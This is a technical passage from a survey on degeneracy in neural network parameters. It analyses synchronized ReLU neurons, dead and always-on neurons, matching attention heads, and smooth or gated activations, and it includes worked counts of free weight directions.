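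Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, defines two neurons as identical on a sample if their on-off lists are equal, which is exactly synchronization. The experiment, however, compares neurons in two different networks. Each network had 32 hidden ReLU neurons and learned to classify points in the plane as inside or outside an ellipse. Kutomanov recorded the neurons' on-off patterns on 16,000 points and paired each neuron in one network with one in the other to minimize the total Jaccard distance (1 minus the similarity).

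The average distance was 0.156. Nine of the 32 pairs had a distance below 0.05, and two were above 0.8. The closest pair had a distance of 0.005, which means the two neurons disagree on around 40 points if they are on for about half of the points. Similar switches therefore arise repeatedly, at least in a small network with two-dimensional inputs, but the experiment didn't measure how many neurons within a layer are synchronized. Kutomanov also warns that different neurons can appear identical if the sample is too small.

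Large blocks seem more likely when the data is made up of distinct clusters. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) trains ReLU networks with 4,096 hidden neurons on inputs from 25 equally common clusters and finds that a substantial fraction of the neurons specialize in one cluster. If all the neurons were spread evenly over the clusters and each was on for exactly the inputs in its own cluster, the layer would have 25 blocks of about 164 neurons.

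The measurements track mean squared activation rather than the on-off pattern, so they don't show that neurons switch on and off together. A neuron passes the main threshold if more than half of its total squared activation comes from one cluster, but it can still be weakly on for inputs from the other 24 clusters, or off for part of its own. Weak activity elsewhere may add little to the mismatch measure, so near-synchronization is plausible, but nobody seems to have checked it.

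### Duplicate neurons and condensation

Much more research exists on neurons with similar weights. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) uses the term condensation for the tendency of neurons in one layer to form groups with similar outputs during training. A common measure is the cosine similarity between the neurons' incoming weight vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. Two ReLU neurons with a cosine similarity of 1 can act as a single neuron, but this is exact only if the vectors include the biases. For instance, max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1) have the same weight on x, but only the first is on when x is between 0 and 1.

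Neurons whose full weight vectors point in the same direction switch on and off together on every possible input. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) uses this to build wide networks from narrow ones without changing the function. It repeatedly splits a neuron into two with the same direction, whose strengths add up to the original's, until the network has the desired width.

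Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, provide the best evidence that near-duplicates form in large trained networks. If two neurons have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical updates, so ordinary training can never separate them. Chen and colleagues show that the noise from training on small random batches can also pull neurons towards this state. They trained two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 on the CIFAR-10 dataset and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and compared the weights of neurons within each layer. (In these convolutional networks, a "neuron" is a channel, which applies the same weights at every position in the image.)

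After training, several layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Chen and colleagues counted two neurons as identical if the distance between their combined weight vectors was within 10% of their norms, which is strict for vectors with so many entries. By this count, higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct neurons. In VGG-16, the share of distinct neurons fell sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512, so much of the added width apparently consisted of copies.

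These clusters are strong evidence of degeneracy, but not of the additional degeneracy that comes from synchronization. Chen and colleagues replaced ReLU, whose extra symmetries would have complicated the comparison, with GELU, which has no on-off switch. Even in a ReLU network, exact duplicates leave weights free to vary because their activations are linearly related. A cluster of ten copies has nine such linear relations, and the formula |S|(q − 1) gives zero additional directions.

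Studies of condensation in transformers also measure weight directions. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) analyzes training mathematically in the limit of very small steps. It uses "condensation" to mean that the rows or columns of a weight matrix come to point in a common direction. Early in training, the MLP and value weights change substantially while the query and key weights barely move. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) measures cosine similarity between the query weights in a model's first layer. In the regime with the highest model complexity, the weights point in unrelated directions, while in the third of the three regimes they cluster tightly around a few directions. These clusters are evidence of low-rank weights, but they have no firing patterns because queries don't pass through a ReLU.

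Synchronization adds freedom only when neurons switch on and off together but compute different preactivations, and none of these weight comparisons can detect that. A direct test would record the firing patterns of a ReLU language model on a large body of text, group neurons whose patterns have high Jaccard similarity, and measure the size of their preactivations on inputs where only some of the group fire. The storage studies already collect firing patterns, so most of the data needed exists.

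## Dead neurons, always-on neurons and pairs never active together

A dead neuron is inactive on every input in the dataset, and an always-on neuron is active on every input. Dead neurons in the same layer are synchronized with one another, and so are always-on neurons, but both kinds have more free weights than other synchronized neurons. They are also much easier to find, so researchers have counted dead neurons even in very large language models.

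### Neurons that are always off

The outgoing weights of a dead neuron multiply zero on every input, so they can take any value. Its incoming weights and bias have no effect either, as long as the neuron stays off. For example, if its preactivations on three inputs are −0.5, −2 and −7, the bias can fall by any amount, or rise by 0.5 before the neuron starts to fire on the first input. If the outgoing weights are first set to zero, this limit disappears, because the neuron can then fire without affecting later layers.

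A dead MLP neuron in OPT 6.7B has 8,193 free directions, one for each of its 4,096 incoming weights, its 4,096 outgoing weights and its bias. Every neuron in the model has three of these, one from the ordinary rescaling and two from layer normalization, which works as in GPT-2. The other 8,190 are free only because the neuron is dead.

Two of the mechanisms that Bushnaq and colleagues describe apply to a dead neuron. Its outgoing weights are free because its activations satisfy the simplest linear relation, aⱼ = 0. Its incoming weights and bias are free because small changes in its preactivation never affect the output, which gives the gradient Gram matrix B a null direction. Synchronization adds no further free directions, because mixing dead neurons with one another only changes weights that are already free.

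### Neurons that are always on

The ReLU has no effect on an always-on neuron, so k such neurons compute a linear map. They form a synchronized block, which an invertible matrix C can mix like any other. Their biases add further freedom. Raising a neuron's bias by t adds t to its activation on every input, and lowering the next layer's biases by t times the neuron's outgoing weights cancels the change. This fails for a neuron that is sometimes off, because the correction would still apply on inputs where the neuron outputs zero. The bias of an always-on neuron can rise without limit, or fall until the smallest preactivation reaches zero.

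The matrix C has k² entries and the biases add k more directions, for a total of k(k + 1). Of these, k are ordinary rescalings, so k² are new. The total is correct for k = 1, where the function u(wx + b) + c has four parameters, but its graph is a line with slope uw and intercept ub + c. Two of the four directions are therefore free, the rescaling and the bias shift. With 100 always-on neurons, there are 10,000 new free directions, only slightly more than one dead neuron adds in OPT 6.7B.

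This count assumes that the neurons' incoming weight vectors are linearly independent, and likewise their outgoing ones. If they are not, some of the neurons are unnecessary. Take three always-on neurons with preactivations p₁ = a₁ + 1, p₂ = a₂ + 2 and p₃ = a₁ + a₂ + 5, so that p₃ = p₁ + p₂ + 2. A neuron in the next layer with weights 1, −1 and 2 receives

p₁ − p₂ + 2p₃ = 3p₁ + p₂ + 4

Changing its first two weights to 3 and 1 and raising its bias by 4 makes the third neuron redundant.

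Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, present an algorithm that shrinks ReLU networks without changing their outputs. The algorithm deletes dead neurons and merges always-on neurons whose incoming weights are linearly dependent. If a whole layer is always on, the algorithm multiplies its weight matrix into the next layer's and removes the layer, though Serra et al. don't expect this to happen in practice.

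The outgoing weights allow a further reduction that the algorithm does not use. If the next layer has K neurons, the always-on block affects it only through K weighted sums of the block's outputs. K always-on neurons can compute these sums, with biases large enough to keep them on, and the next layer's biases can subtract the excess. In one group of digit classifiers that Serra and colleagues trained, an average of 58 of the 100 neurons in the second hidden layer were always on, and that layer fed ten outputs. The algorithm merged none of these always-on neurons, although ten neurons could replace them.

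### Pairs that are never on together

Let neuron j feed neuron i in the next layer through the weight Wᵢⱼ. The weight's gradient is the product of aⱼ, which is zero when neuron j is off, and the downstream derivative, which is zero when neuron i is off. If no input in the data turns both neurons on, the gradient is zero on every input and the weight is free.

| Input | aⱼ | pᵢ | pᵢ after adding t to Wᵢⱼ |
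| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 2 | −6 | −6 + 2t |
| x₂ | 1 | −1 | −1 + t |
| x₃ | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In this example, neuron i stays off on x₁ and x₂ as long as t is at most 1. t has no lower limit, because a negative t only pushes the preactivations further below zero. The pair frees only this weight. Both neurons are on for some inputs, so their other weights can still matter.

The weight is free because the linear relation aⱼ = 0 holds on every input where neuron i is on. None of the three mechanisms covers this case when applied to the whole dataset, since neuron j is sometimes active, later layers respond to neuron i, and the firing patterns differ. The K-FAC approximation misses this freedom because it averages activations and derivatives separately. If the derivative with respect to pᵢ is 1 whenever neuron i is on, K-FAC estimates the second derivative of the loss as 2 × 5/3 × 1/3, or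 about 1.1, but the true value is zero.

In a small dataset, many pairs of neurons are never active together just by chance. If two unrelated neurons are each on for 3.3% of inputs, the average rate in OPT 6.7B, they have a 34% chance of never being on together in 1,000 inputs and about a 0.002% chance in 10,000. Transformers have no exact equivalent of these pairs between MLPs, because one MLP's output reaches the next through the residual stream, so no single weight connects their hidden neurons.

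### Folds that no longer show

The output of a ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of its input, and each neuron can add a fold at the inputs where it switches on or off. A fold is redundant if the output follows the same linear function on both sides of it. A redundant fold can move without changing the network's function, but often only until it reaches a place where the function does bend.

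Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Dimension of Feedfoward ReLU Neural Networks*, analyze a network with one input, two hidden neurons, a ReLU on the output and seven parameters. One setting that meets the conditions of their second example is

f(x) = max(0, −max(0, −x − 1) + max(0, x − 1) − 1)

This function equals max(0, x − 2). The second hidden neuron turns on at x = 1, but the output neuron stays off until x = 2, so the hidden neuron's fold at x = 1 does not appear in the function. Lowering the hidden neuron's bias by 0.5 and raising the output bias by 0.5 moves the fold to x = 1.5 without changing the function. Matching bias changes like these can move the fold any distance to the left, or to the right as far as x = 2.

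The first hidden neuron is on only for x below −1, where the output neuron is off. The hidden neuron is not dead, but its incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight can all change slightly without changing the network's output. These three free directions, the sliding fold and the rescaling of the second neuron make five free directions out of seven. At other settings, where the folds of both hidden neurons appear in the network's output, the only free directions are the two rescalings.

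Which mechanism explains a redundant fold depends on what hides it:

| Why the fold does not show | What can change | Mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The neuron's outgoing weights are all zero | Its incoming weights and bias | Low-rank Jacobians |
| Two neurons have equal incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights | The incoming weights of both, by the same amount | Low-rank Jacobians |
| The next layer's neurons are on only where this neuron is on | Its bias and the next layer's biases | Always-on neurons, restricted to those inputs |
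| Two neurons switch at the same place in opposite directions, as in max(0, x − s) − max(0, s − x) = x − s | Both biases and the next layer's bias | None of the three |

In the last case, every input except x = s turns on exactly one of the two neurons, so their firing patterns add up to 1. This differs from synchronization, which requires the two patterns to be equal. Different weight changes can move a fold in the same way, so any classification of redundant folds is uncertain until one specifies which weights change.

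### Off for every input, or only on the data

Grigsby and colleagues list four ways in which a ReLU network can have extra free directions that hold for every possible input:

- No input can turn a certain neuron on, even after small changes to its weights.
- Two neurons in consecutive layers are never on together.
- A later ReLU flattens folds that earlier layers created, which hides the effect of some earlier weights.
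- The activations of a layer lie in a smaller flat subspace, at least where a neuron of the next layer is on.

The first case arises, for instance, when a neuron after the first hidden layer has a negative bias and only negative incoming weights, because the activations it receives are never negative. If the signs of the weights and bias are random, a neuron with five incoming weights has a 1 in 64 chance of this, and one with 100 has a negligible chance.

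By their count, a dead neuron reduces the number of parameters that independently affect the function by twice the layer width, and a pair of neurons that are never active together reduces it by one. Neither number matches the spacing of one layer width that they found in their random networks.

Showing that a neuron is off for every valid input takes a proof. Serra and colleagues used mixed-integer linear programming, an optimization method that can establish that no image with pixel values between 0 and 1 turns a given neuron on. They trained digit classifiers with two hidden layers, 31 networks for each setting, some with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. For networks with 100 neurons per hidden layer, the averages were:

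| Penalty | Accuracy | Always off, out of 200 | Always on, out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 98.00% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 29.7 | 29.1 |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 61.6 | 93.4 |

Without the penalty, no network had any dead or always-on neurons. The smaller penalty slightly improved accuracy and left about 30 neurons dead. These account for about 17,500 of the network's 89,610 parameters, or 20%, most of them incoming weights in the first layer.

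These proofs are too slow for very large networks, so Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested a shortcut that uses only the training images in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*. The digit dataset MNIST has 60,000 training images, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 50,000 each. On average, 32% of neurons were either always on or always off on the MNIST training images, 41% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on CIFAR-100. Only about 1% of these neurons changed state on the test images. With this many training images, a neuron that is always on or always off usually stays that way on new images from the same source, but this is little evidence of how it behaves on unusual images.

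Free weights can be large. Serra and colleagues found that their exact method removes some connections whose weights are among the largest 1% in the network. A method that prunes the smallest weights first would keep these connections almost to the end.

### Dead neurons in language models

Nobody can check a language model on every possible text, so all the counts come from samples. If a neuron does not fire on any of n independent tokens, one can be 95% confident that it fires on fewer than about 3 in every n tokens. Tokens from the same document are not independent, which weakens this bound.

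*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) searched the OPT models, which use ordinary ReLUs, for neurons that never fire. Most newer models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums, applies an activation function to one (the gate) and multiplies the result by the other. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) trained models with ReLU gates. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) examined two existing gated models, Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2.

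| Model | Sample | Test for "dead" | Dead neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-66B | Over 20 million tokens | Never on | Over 70% in some layers |
| Gated ReLU models of Cetin and colleagues | About 1 million tokens | Never on | Over 30% |
| Rnj-1 (8.3 billion parameters) | 1,000 gradient steps, repeated on four datasets | Very small activations and gradients | About 5,630 of 524,288 (1.1%) |
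| Laguna-XS.2, first layer only | Four datasets | Very small activations and gradients | About 2,340 of 8,192 (28.6%) |

OPT-66B has 36,864 hidden neurons per MLP, each with 18,433 weights and biases. A layer with 70% dead neurons therefore has about 476 million free parameters out of 680 million. All the dead neurons are in the first half of the network, and larger OPT models have a higher proportion of them.

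Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons that never fired in their sample may respond to patterns too rare to appear in it. Their other findings make this plausible. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the remaining neurons also fire most rarely. OPT-66B has 5,351 neurons that each detect one small group of tokens, often variants of a single word. Such a neuron would look dead if its tokens were missing from the sample. Other neurons fire only at the first few positions of a text, so they would also look dead in a sample of passages cut from the middle of documents.

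Cetin and colleagues use a sample about twenty times smaller. A neuron that fires once per million tokens has a 37% chance of looking dead in a sample of that size, and almost no chance in 20 million tokens. They also penalize the size of the activations during training, which leaves more than 99% of them at zero, so the 30% figure is not typical of gated models.

A dead ReLU gate frees a larger share of a neuron's weights than an ordinary dead ReLU. Without biases, a gated neuron in a model of width d has 3d weights: d for the gate, d for the weighted sum it multiplies, and d outgoing. If the gate is always off, the weights in that sum and the outgoing weights can take any value, and only the gate's weights are constrained.

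Calling a neuron with a smooth gate "dead" requires choosing a threshold. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that Swish (also called SiLU) gives small negative values when its input is slightly negative. At an input of −1 it gives −0.27, so the neuron still affects the output, with the opposite sign. They found neurons for which these negative values matter.

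*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama, Qwen and Mistral models consistently have few dead neurons, and suggests that SiLU is the reason. OPT-6.7B and Phi-2 have more, in their initial layers. If "dead" means an output of exactly zero, this difference follows almost directly from the activation function and is weak evidence of how many neurons are unnecessary. *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025) finds that replacing some of the ReLUs in a layer with sine functions left substantially fewer dead neurons in small networks, with 20 training runs for each design.

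Dewulf and colleagues count a neuron as dead if its average activation is below 5% of the layer's median and its share of the gradient is below 1% of the average for both sets of incoming weights. More than 99% of the neurons that are dead on one dataset are dead on all the others, which include web text, code and mathematics. This is good evidence that they are not simply specialized for one kind of text. In Rnj-1 they are mostly in the first ten layers, much as in OPT. The researchers attribute the dead neurons to Muon, the optimizer that trained both models.

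A neuron can pass this test without its weights being free. If activations in the layer typically have size 1, a neuron just under the threshold has activations of size 0.05. If that neuron feeds the output directly, each of its outgoing weights can move by only about 0.2 at a tolerance of ε = 0.0001. Many of these neurons may lie far below the threshold, so their weights could have much more freedom than this.

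## Attention heads with matching patterns, and smooth activation functions

Attention heads can share a switch much as ReLU neurons do. The switch is a head's pattern, the weights Aᵢⱼ with which position i in the text averages the values from each position j. For each i, the weights are positive and sum to 1. If V and O are the head's value and output matrices and xⱼ is the normalized residual stream vector at position j, the head adds

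O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

to the residual stream at position i. The pattern decides which positions count, and V and O decide what the head copies from them.

### Two heads that act as one

Suppose two heads in the same layer have the same pattern on all the data. Together they add

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (O₁V₁ + O₂V₂) xⱼ

Let d be the width of a head. Stacking V₁ on top of V₂ gives a matrix V with 2d rows, and placing O₁ beside O₂ gives a matrix O with 2d columns. The sum in brackets is then OV, so the pair computes exactly what one head of width 2d would. Inserting C⁻¹C between O and V leaves the product unchanged for any invertible 2d × 2d matrix C, which gives 4d² degrees of freedom. The two heads already have 2d² of these when their patterns differ, so matching patterns add another 2d². For d = 64, that is 8,192 additional degrees of freedom, compared with two for a synchronized pair of ReLU neurons.

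The entries of C can be negative here. Mixing the values of two heads does not change their queries or keys, so their attention patterns stay the same. The directions therefore remain free however far the weights move along them, as long as C is invertible.

Bushnaq and colleagues state the count as 2d² for each synchronized head, but the algebra gives 2d² for each pair. A group of k matching heads has k(k − 1)d² new directions. In GPT-2 small, a layer has 12 heads of width 64 and 1,179,648 value and output weights:

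| Matching heads | New free directions | Share of the layer's value and output weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8,192 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 24,576 | 2.1% |
| 6 | 122,880 | 10.4% |
| 12 | 540,672 | 45.8% |

#### The full-rank condition

The count of 2d² holds only if the two heads copy different information. Bushnaq and colleagues require V₁ and V₂ each to have full rank, but this is not quite enough, because two full-rank matrices can be equal, and if V₁ = V₂ the heads copy the same information.

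Let q be the number of linearly independent coordinates among the pair's 2d value coordinates. If each head's own values are independent and O has 2d independent columns, the matching attention patterns add 2d(q − d) directions. For d = 64, that is 8,192 when q = 128, 4,096 when q = 96, and none when q = 64. When q = 64, the heads are duplicates up to a linear map, and the extra freedom comes from linear relations between their outputs instead. In GPT-2 small, those relations leave 64 × 768 = 49,152 output weights free.

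Trained models seem to come close to q = 2d. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the overlap between the matrices of a layer's heads as the sum of their separate ranks minus their joint rank. In OLMo-2 7B, the overlap of the key matrices grew steeply during training, while the value matrices stayed nearly orthogonal. On real text, the values of different heads can still be partly dependent on each other, because some directions of the residual stream vary much more than others. *HydraHead* (2026) compares the outputs of heads in Qwen3-1.7B and finds a nearly orthogonal pair in most layers. Each layer has 16 heads, which form 120 pairs, so one such pair is weak evidence about the rest.

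The same study of linear predictability found that five other heads are enough to predict a head's keys with an average R² of 0.76. This does not by itself leave any weights free to vary. A head's scores don't depend on other heads' keys, so a relation between the keys of different heads does not let the query weights change without changing the scores. Two heads with related keys can also have very different attention patterns if their queries differ.

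### How similar the patterns of trained heads are

Exact matches are less likely for attention heads than for ReLU neurons. Two neurons with different weights can still be active on exactly the same inputs in a finite dataset. Attention patterns take continuous values, so two heads match exactly only if, for each query position i, the difference between their scores is the same at every key position j.

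Near matches are common by some measures. In *CHAI*, Agarwal, Acun and colleagues (2024) examined LLaMA-7B, which has 32 heads per layer. In one layer, the heads formed three clusters, with correlations above 0.95 between the attention weights of heads in the same cluster. Two clusters were pairs, and the third contained the other 28 heads. If all the heads in each cluster matched exactly, the layer would have about 12.5 million new free directions, equal to 37% of the number of its value and output weights. The correlation between heads, averaged over 1,024 samples of web text, was very low in the first layer and rose with depth.

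Agarwal and colleagues then computed only one pattern per cluster and reused it for the other heads in the cluster, while each head kept its own values. This removed up to 21.4% of the stored keys and values. Only keys were removed, and keys make up half of the total, so up to about 43% of the heads were using another head's pattern. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 79.8% to 77.8%. When the heads in a cluster also shared values, it fell to 61.9%. So these heads attend to similar places but copy different things, and this combination adds free directions.

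However, the clusters changed with the text, and the method chose them again after the first five tokens of each request. Weights are free to vary only if the same heads match on every text, so the relevant test is the version with fixed clusters, which lost between 0.8 and 4.3 percentage points on five benchmarks.

Later studies disagree somewhat about where in the network heads are most alike. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between attention matrices in GPT-style models with 2 to 12 layers, and found that heads were most alike in the early and late layers and most distinct in the middle. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in the overlap between the tokens that heads attend to. The low correlation in the first layer of LLaMA-7B doesn't fit this pattern, though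 the models and measures differ.

Attention heads can also rank tokens similarly but give them different weights. In *ProxyAttn*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) ranked tokens in 8,000-token texts and found that the top 1,024 for one head of Llama 3.1 8B also receive most of the attention of other heads, except in the first layer. The heads differed mainly in how sharply they concentrated attention on the top-ranked tokens. A single averaged head could select text blocks for all 32 heads in a layer with little loss of accuracy. But a shared ranking is not enough to let parameters vary without changing the output, because two heads with attention weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) rank three tokens identically but mix their values in different proportions.

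### What a mismatch costs

Let A be head 1's pattern and A′ head 2's. Suppose C adds t times head 2's values to head 1's, and O₂ changes to O₂ − tO₁ to compensate. The layer's output at position i then changes by

t · O₁ Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − A′ᵢⱼ) V₂xⱼ

To put numbers on this, assume that the value vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, that O₁ preserves lengths, and that the layer's output is the network's output. If both patterns have the same sum of squares a² and their cosine similarity is ρ, the behavioral loss is

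2a²(1 − ρ)t²

Without the compensating change to O₂ it would be a²t². A similarity of 0.95 therefore reduces the loss by a factor of ten, which lets the weights move about three times as far. For heads that put nearly all their attention on one token, a² is about 1:

| Cosine similarity | Loss at t = 1 | Largest t at ε = 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.22 |
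| 0.99995 | 0.0001 | 1 |

Heads that spread their attention evenly over 100 tokens have a² = 0.01 and reach t = 1 at a similarity of 0.995. Either way, the similarity of 0.95 that defines a cluster in LLaMA-7B is well below the similarity needed for the weights to be free at this tolerance.

#### Attention sinks inflate the similarity

Much of the measured similarity between heads comes from the first token of the text. Many heads put most of their attention there whatever the token is, a pattern known as an attention sink. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, counted the heads that give the first token an average weight above 0.3 on texts of 64 tokens, compared with about 0.07 if attention were spread evenly. When the text began with a start-of-text marker, 93% of heads in Llama-2-7B, 99% in Llama-3.2-3B and 98% in Mistral-7B exceeded 0.3. Without the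 marker, the share in Mistral-7B fell to 3%, so how similar its heads look depends on whether the marker is included.

The first token affects the output much less than these weights suggest. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) found that the first token's value vector is short in all five models studied, with a median length 0.05 to 0.30 times that of a typical value vector in the same head.

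Suppose two heads each give the first token a weight of 0.9 and put the remaining 0.1 on different words. The cosine similarity of their attention patterns is 0.81/0.82, or 0.988. If the first token's value has length 0.1 and the words' values have length 1, the first token contributes 0.09 to each head's output and the word contributes 0.1, so more than half of what each head copies comes from a word the other ignores. Mixing the heads' values increases the loss by 0.02t² with the compensating change to O₂ and by 0.018t² without it, so the near-match brings no freedom.

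*Learn from the Past* (2025) reports a related effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where the similarity between patterns shifts markedly once the first token's weight passes 90%. A better measure would weight each difference in attention by the length of the value vector it multiplies. According to Kiya and colleagues, recent architectures such as Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss are designed to reduce sinks, which should also make plain similarity scores more informative.

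Heads with very simple patterns are the most promising candidates for near-exact matches. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most heads in Gemma-3-4B attend either to the start marker or to the current position, and appear to do so on any text. This judgment is based on pictures of the patterns, not a similarity score. Two heads that attend only to the current position have equal patterns on every text, so the count of 2d² applies.

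Heads that attend only to the start marker have far more freedom in their weights. The marker comes first and can't attend to later tokens, so its residual stream vector is the same for every text. Such a head therefore adds the same vector at every position in every text. In a model of width 768, a head of width 64 has 98,304 value and output weights, and keeping that vector fixed removes only 768 dimensions of freedom. In practice, these heads always give some attention to other tokens, whose longer value vectors limit how far the weights can move.

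### Heads that share keys and values

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. If two heads in the same group also have matching attention patterns, only the sum of their output matrices, O₁ + O₂, affects the model's output, so any matrix can be added to O₁ and subtracted from O₂. In Qwen3-4B, which has a width of 2,560 and heads of width 128, this frees 2,560 × 128 = 327,680 weights. Two matching heads with separate values would gain 2 × 128² = 32,768.

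Chen (2026) reports in *VSPrefill* that attention patterns in Qwen3-4B are highly consistent among heads in the same group and diverge between groups. This is plausible because heads in a group share keys, but the evidence is heatmaps without a similarity score, so it can't show whether the patterns match closely enough to produce degeneracy.

Mixing values between groups is harder than mixing them between ordinary heads, because adding group 2's values to group 1's changes what every head in group 1 copies. In general, canceling the change requires a head in group 2 with the same attention pattern for each head in group 1, so one matching pair is not enough when each group has four heads.

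### GELU neurons

Smooth activation functions have no exact on and off states, so neurons that use them can be synchronized only approximately. GELU is within 0.01 of ReLU for preactivations beyond about ±2.7. Swish approaches ReLU more slowly and is that close only beyond about ±6.5. If two GELU neurons have preactivations that are either both above 3 or both below −3 on every input, adding a positive multiple of one preactivation to the other keeps both out of the curved region around zero, so the neurons behave almost like a synchronized ReLU pair.

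GELU neurons can also be nearly linear in the middle, if their preactivations stay in a narrow range. Take two neurons with preactivations z₁ and z₂ close to zero and outgoing weights of 1. Near zero, the Taylor expansion of GELU is

g(z) ≈ z/2 + 0.40z²

Add t·z₂ to the first preactivation and subtract t from the second neuron's outgoing weight. The sum of the two contributions changes by

g(z₁ + tz₂) − g(z₁) − t·g(z₂) ≈ 0.40 · [2t·z₁z₂ + (t² − t)·z₂²]

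The linear terms cancel, and at t = 1 the change is 0.80·z₁z₂. If z₁ and z₂ vary independently with a root-mean-square size of 0.1, the loss is about 0.00006, which is within a tolerance of 0.0001. Without the correction to the outgoing weight, the loss would be 0.0025. But the loss grows with the fourth power of the root-mean-square size, so at a size of 0.3 it is 0.005, fifty times the tolerance.

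The narrow range doesn't have to be around zero, because the next layer's biases can absorb a constant. GELU's second derivative is zero at ±1.41, so neurons with preactivations near those values can vary more widely before the curvature matters. In all these cases, t can't grow indefinitely, because a large t pushes the first preactivation out of the narrow range. It seems that no one has measured how many neurons in real language models stay within such a range.

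### Gated neurons

SwiGLU, the gated design in Llama and Qwen models, changes the condition. Write s for a neuron's gate value after Swish and p for the weighted sum that it multiplies. With outgoing weights u₁ and u₂, two neurons contribute

u₁s₁p₁ + u₂s₂p₂

Add t·p₂ to p₁ and subtract t·c·u₁ from u₂, for some constant c. The contribution changes by

t · u₁ · p₂ · (s₁ − c·s₂)

This is zero on all the data if s₁ = c·s₂, so the gates must be equal up to a constant factor. Having the same sign is not enough, even with ReLU gates. If one neuron's gate values on two inputs are 1 and 3 and the other's are 2 and 2, both gates are on for both inputs, but c would have to be 0.5 on the first input and 1.5 on the second.

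When the gates are proportional, the mixing matrix can have negative entries, as with attention heads, because it changes only p. A group of k such neurons has k(k − 1) new free directions. Even a small mismatch between the gates sharply limits movement along these directions. If u₁ is 1, p₂ has size 1 and s₁ − c·s₂ has size 0.05, the loss is 0.0025t², so t can reach only 0.2 before the loss exceeds a tolerance of 0.0001.

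Proportional gate values are hard to get with Swish. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 multiplies the gate value by 2.4, while doubling it from −1 to −2 multiplies the gate value by 0.9. Two Swish gates with proportional inputs therefore don't have proportional values, whereas two ReLU gates do if the factor is positive. With Swish, the realistic candidates for proportional gates are neurons with nearly identical gate weights and neurons whose gates hardly vary across the data.

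## Counting the free directions exactly

The mechanisms overlap, so adding their separate counts overstates the total. Suppose 100 activations feed 100 neurons through a 100 × 100 weight matrix. On the data, the activations span only 80 dimensions, and the layer's gradient Gram matrix B has rank 50. Each of the 20 linear relations among the activations gives 100 flat directions, for a count of 2,000. Each of the 50 null directions of B also gives 100, for a count of 5,000, so the two counts add up to 7,000.

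The two families of flat directions overlap. If c is a linear relation and v is a null direction, changing every weight Wᵢⱼ by t·vᵢcⱼ belongs to both. There are 20 × 50 = 1,000 independent changes of this kind, so the two mechanisms together give 6,000 flat directions. Counting the dimensions spanned by the gradients gives the same total. Each weight gradient is the product of a vector of downstream derivatives from a 50-dimensional space and a vector of activations from an 80-dimensional space. Such products span at most 80 × 50 = 4,000 dimensions, which leaves 10,000 − 4,000 = 6,000 flat directions.

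This number is a minimum, because the products can span fewer than 4,000 dimensions. If the dataset has only 80 inputs and the network has one output, there are 80 gradient vectors, so at least 9,920 directions are flat. Pairs of neurons that are never on together also reduce the span. K-FAC would give exactly 6,000 in every case, because it treats activations and derivatives as independent.

### Two synchronized neurons with one output

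Synchronization overlaps with the other mechanisms too. Take two synchronized neurons, each with ten incoming weights (w₁ and w₂) and one outgoing weight (u₁ and u₂) to the same output. Suppose the inputs that turn the neurons on span all ten dimensions. When the neurons are on, they add (u₁w₁ + u₂w₂)·x to the output. The output depends on these 22 weights only through the ten entries of u₁w₁ + u₂w₂, so 12 of the 22 parameter directions are free.

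The block has 4 free directions, from the 2 × 2 matrix C, and the Jacobians give 10. The Jacobians give 10 because the output depends on the two preactivations only through u₁p₁ + u₂p₂. With u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 2, adding 2z to w₁ and subtracting z from w₂ leaves the output unchanged for any vector z of ten numbers. The two counts overlap when z is a combination of w₁ and w₂, because a suitable matrix C then makes the same change without altering the outgoing weights. These combinations form a two-dimensional family, so the total is 4 + 10 − 2 = 12. Two of the 12 are ordinary rescalings, and the other ten exist only because the neurons are synchronized on this data.

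A general formula follows for a block S with m incoming activations and K outputs. Let q be the rank of the incoming weight matrix W_S and ρ the rank of the outgoing matrix U_S. Small changes dW and dU alter the product U_S W_S by U_S dW + dU W_S, and these alterations span ρm + qK − ρq dimensions. Subtracting this from the block's |S|(m + K) parameters leaves

(|S| − ρ)·m + (|S| − q)·K + ρ·q

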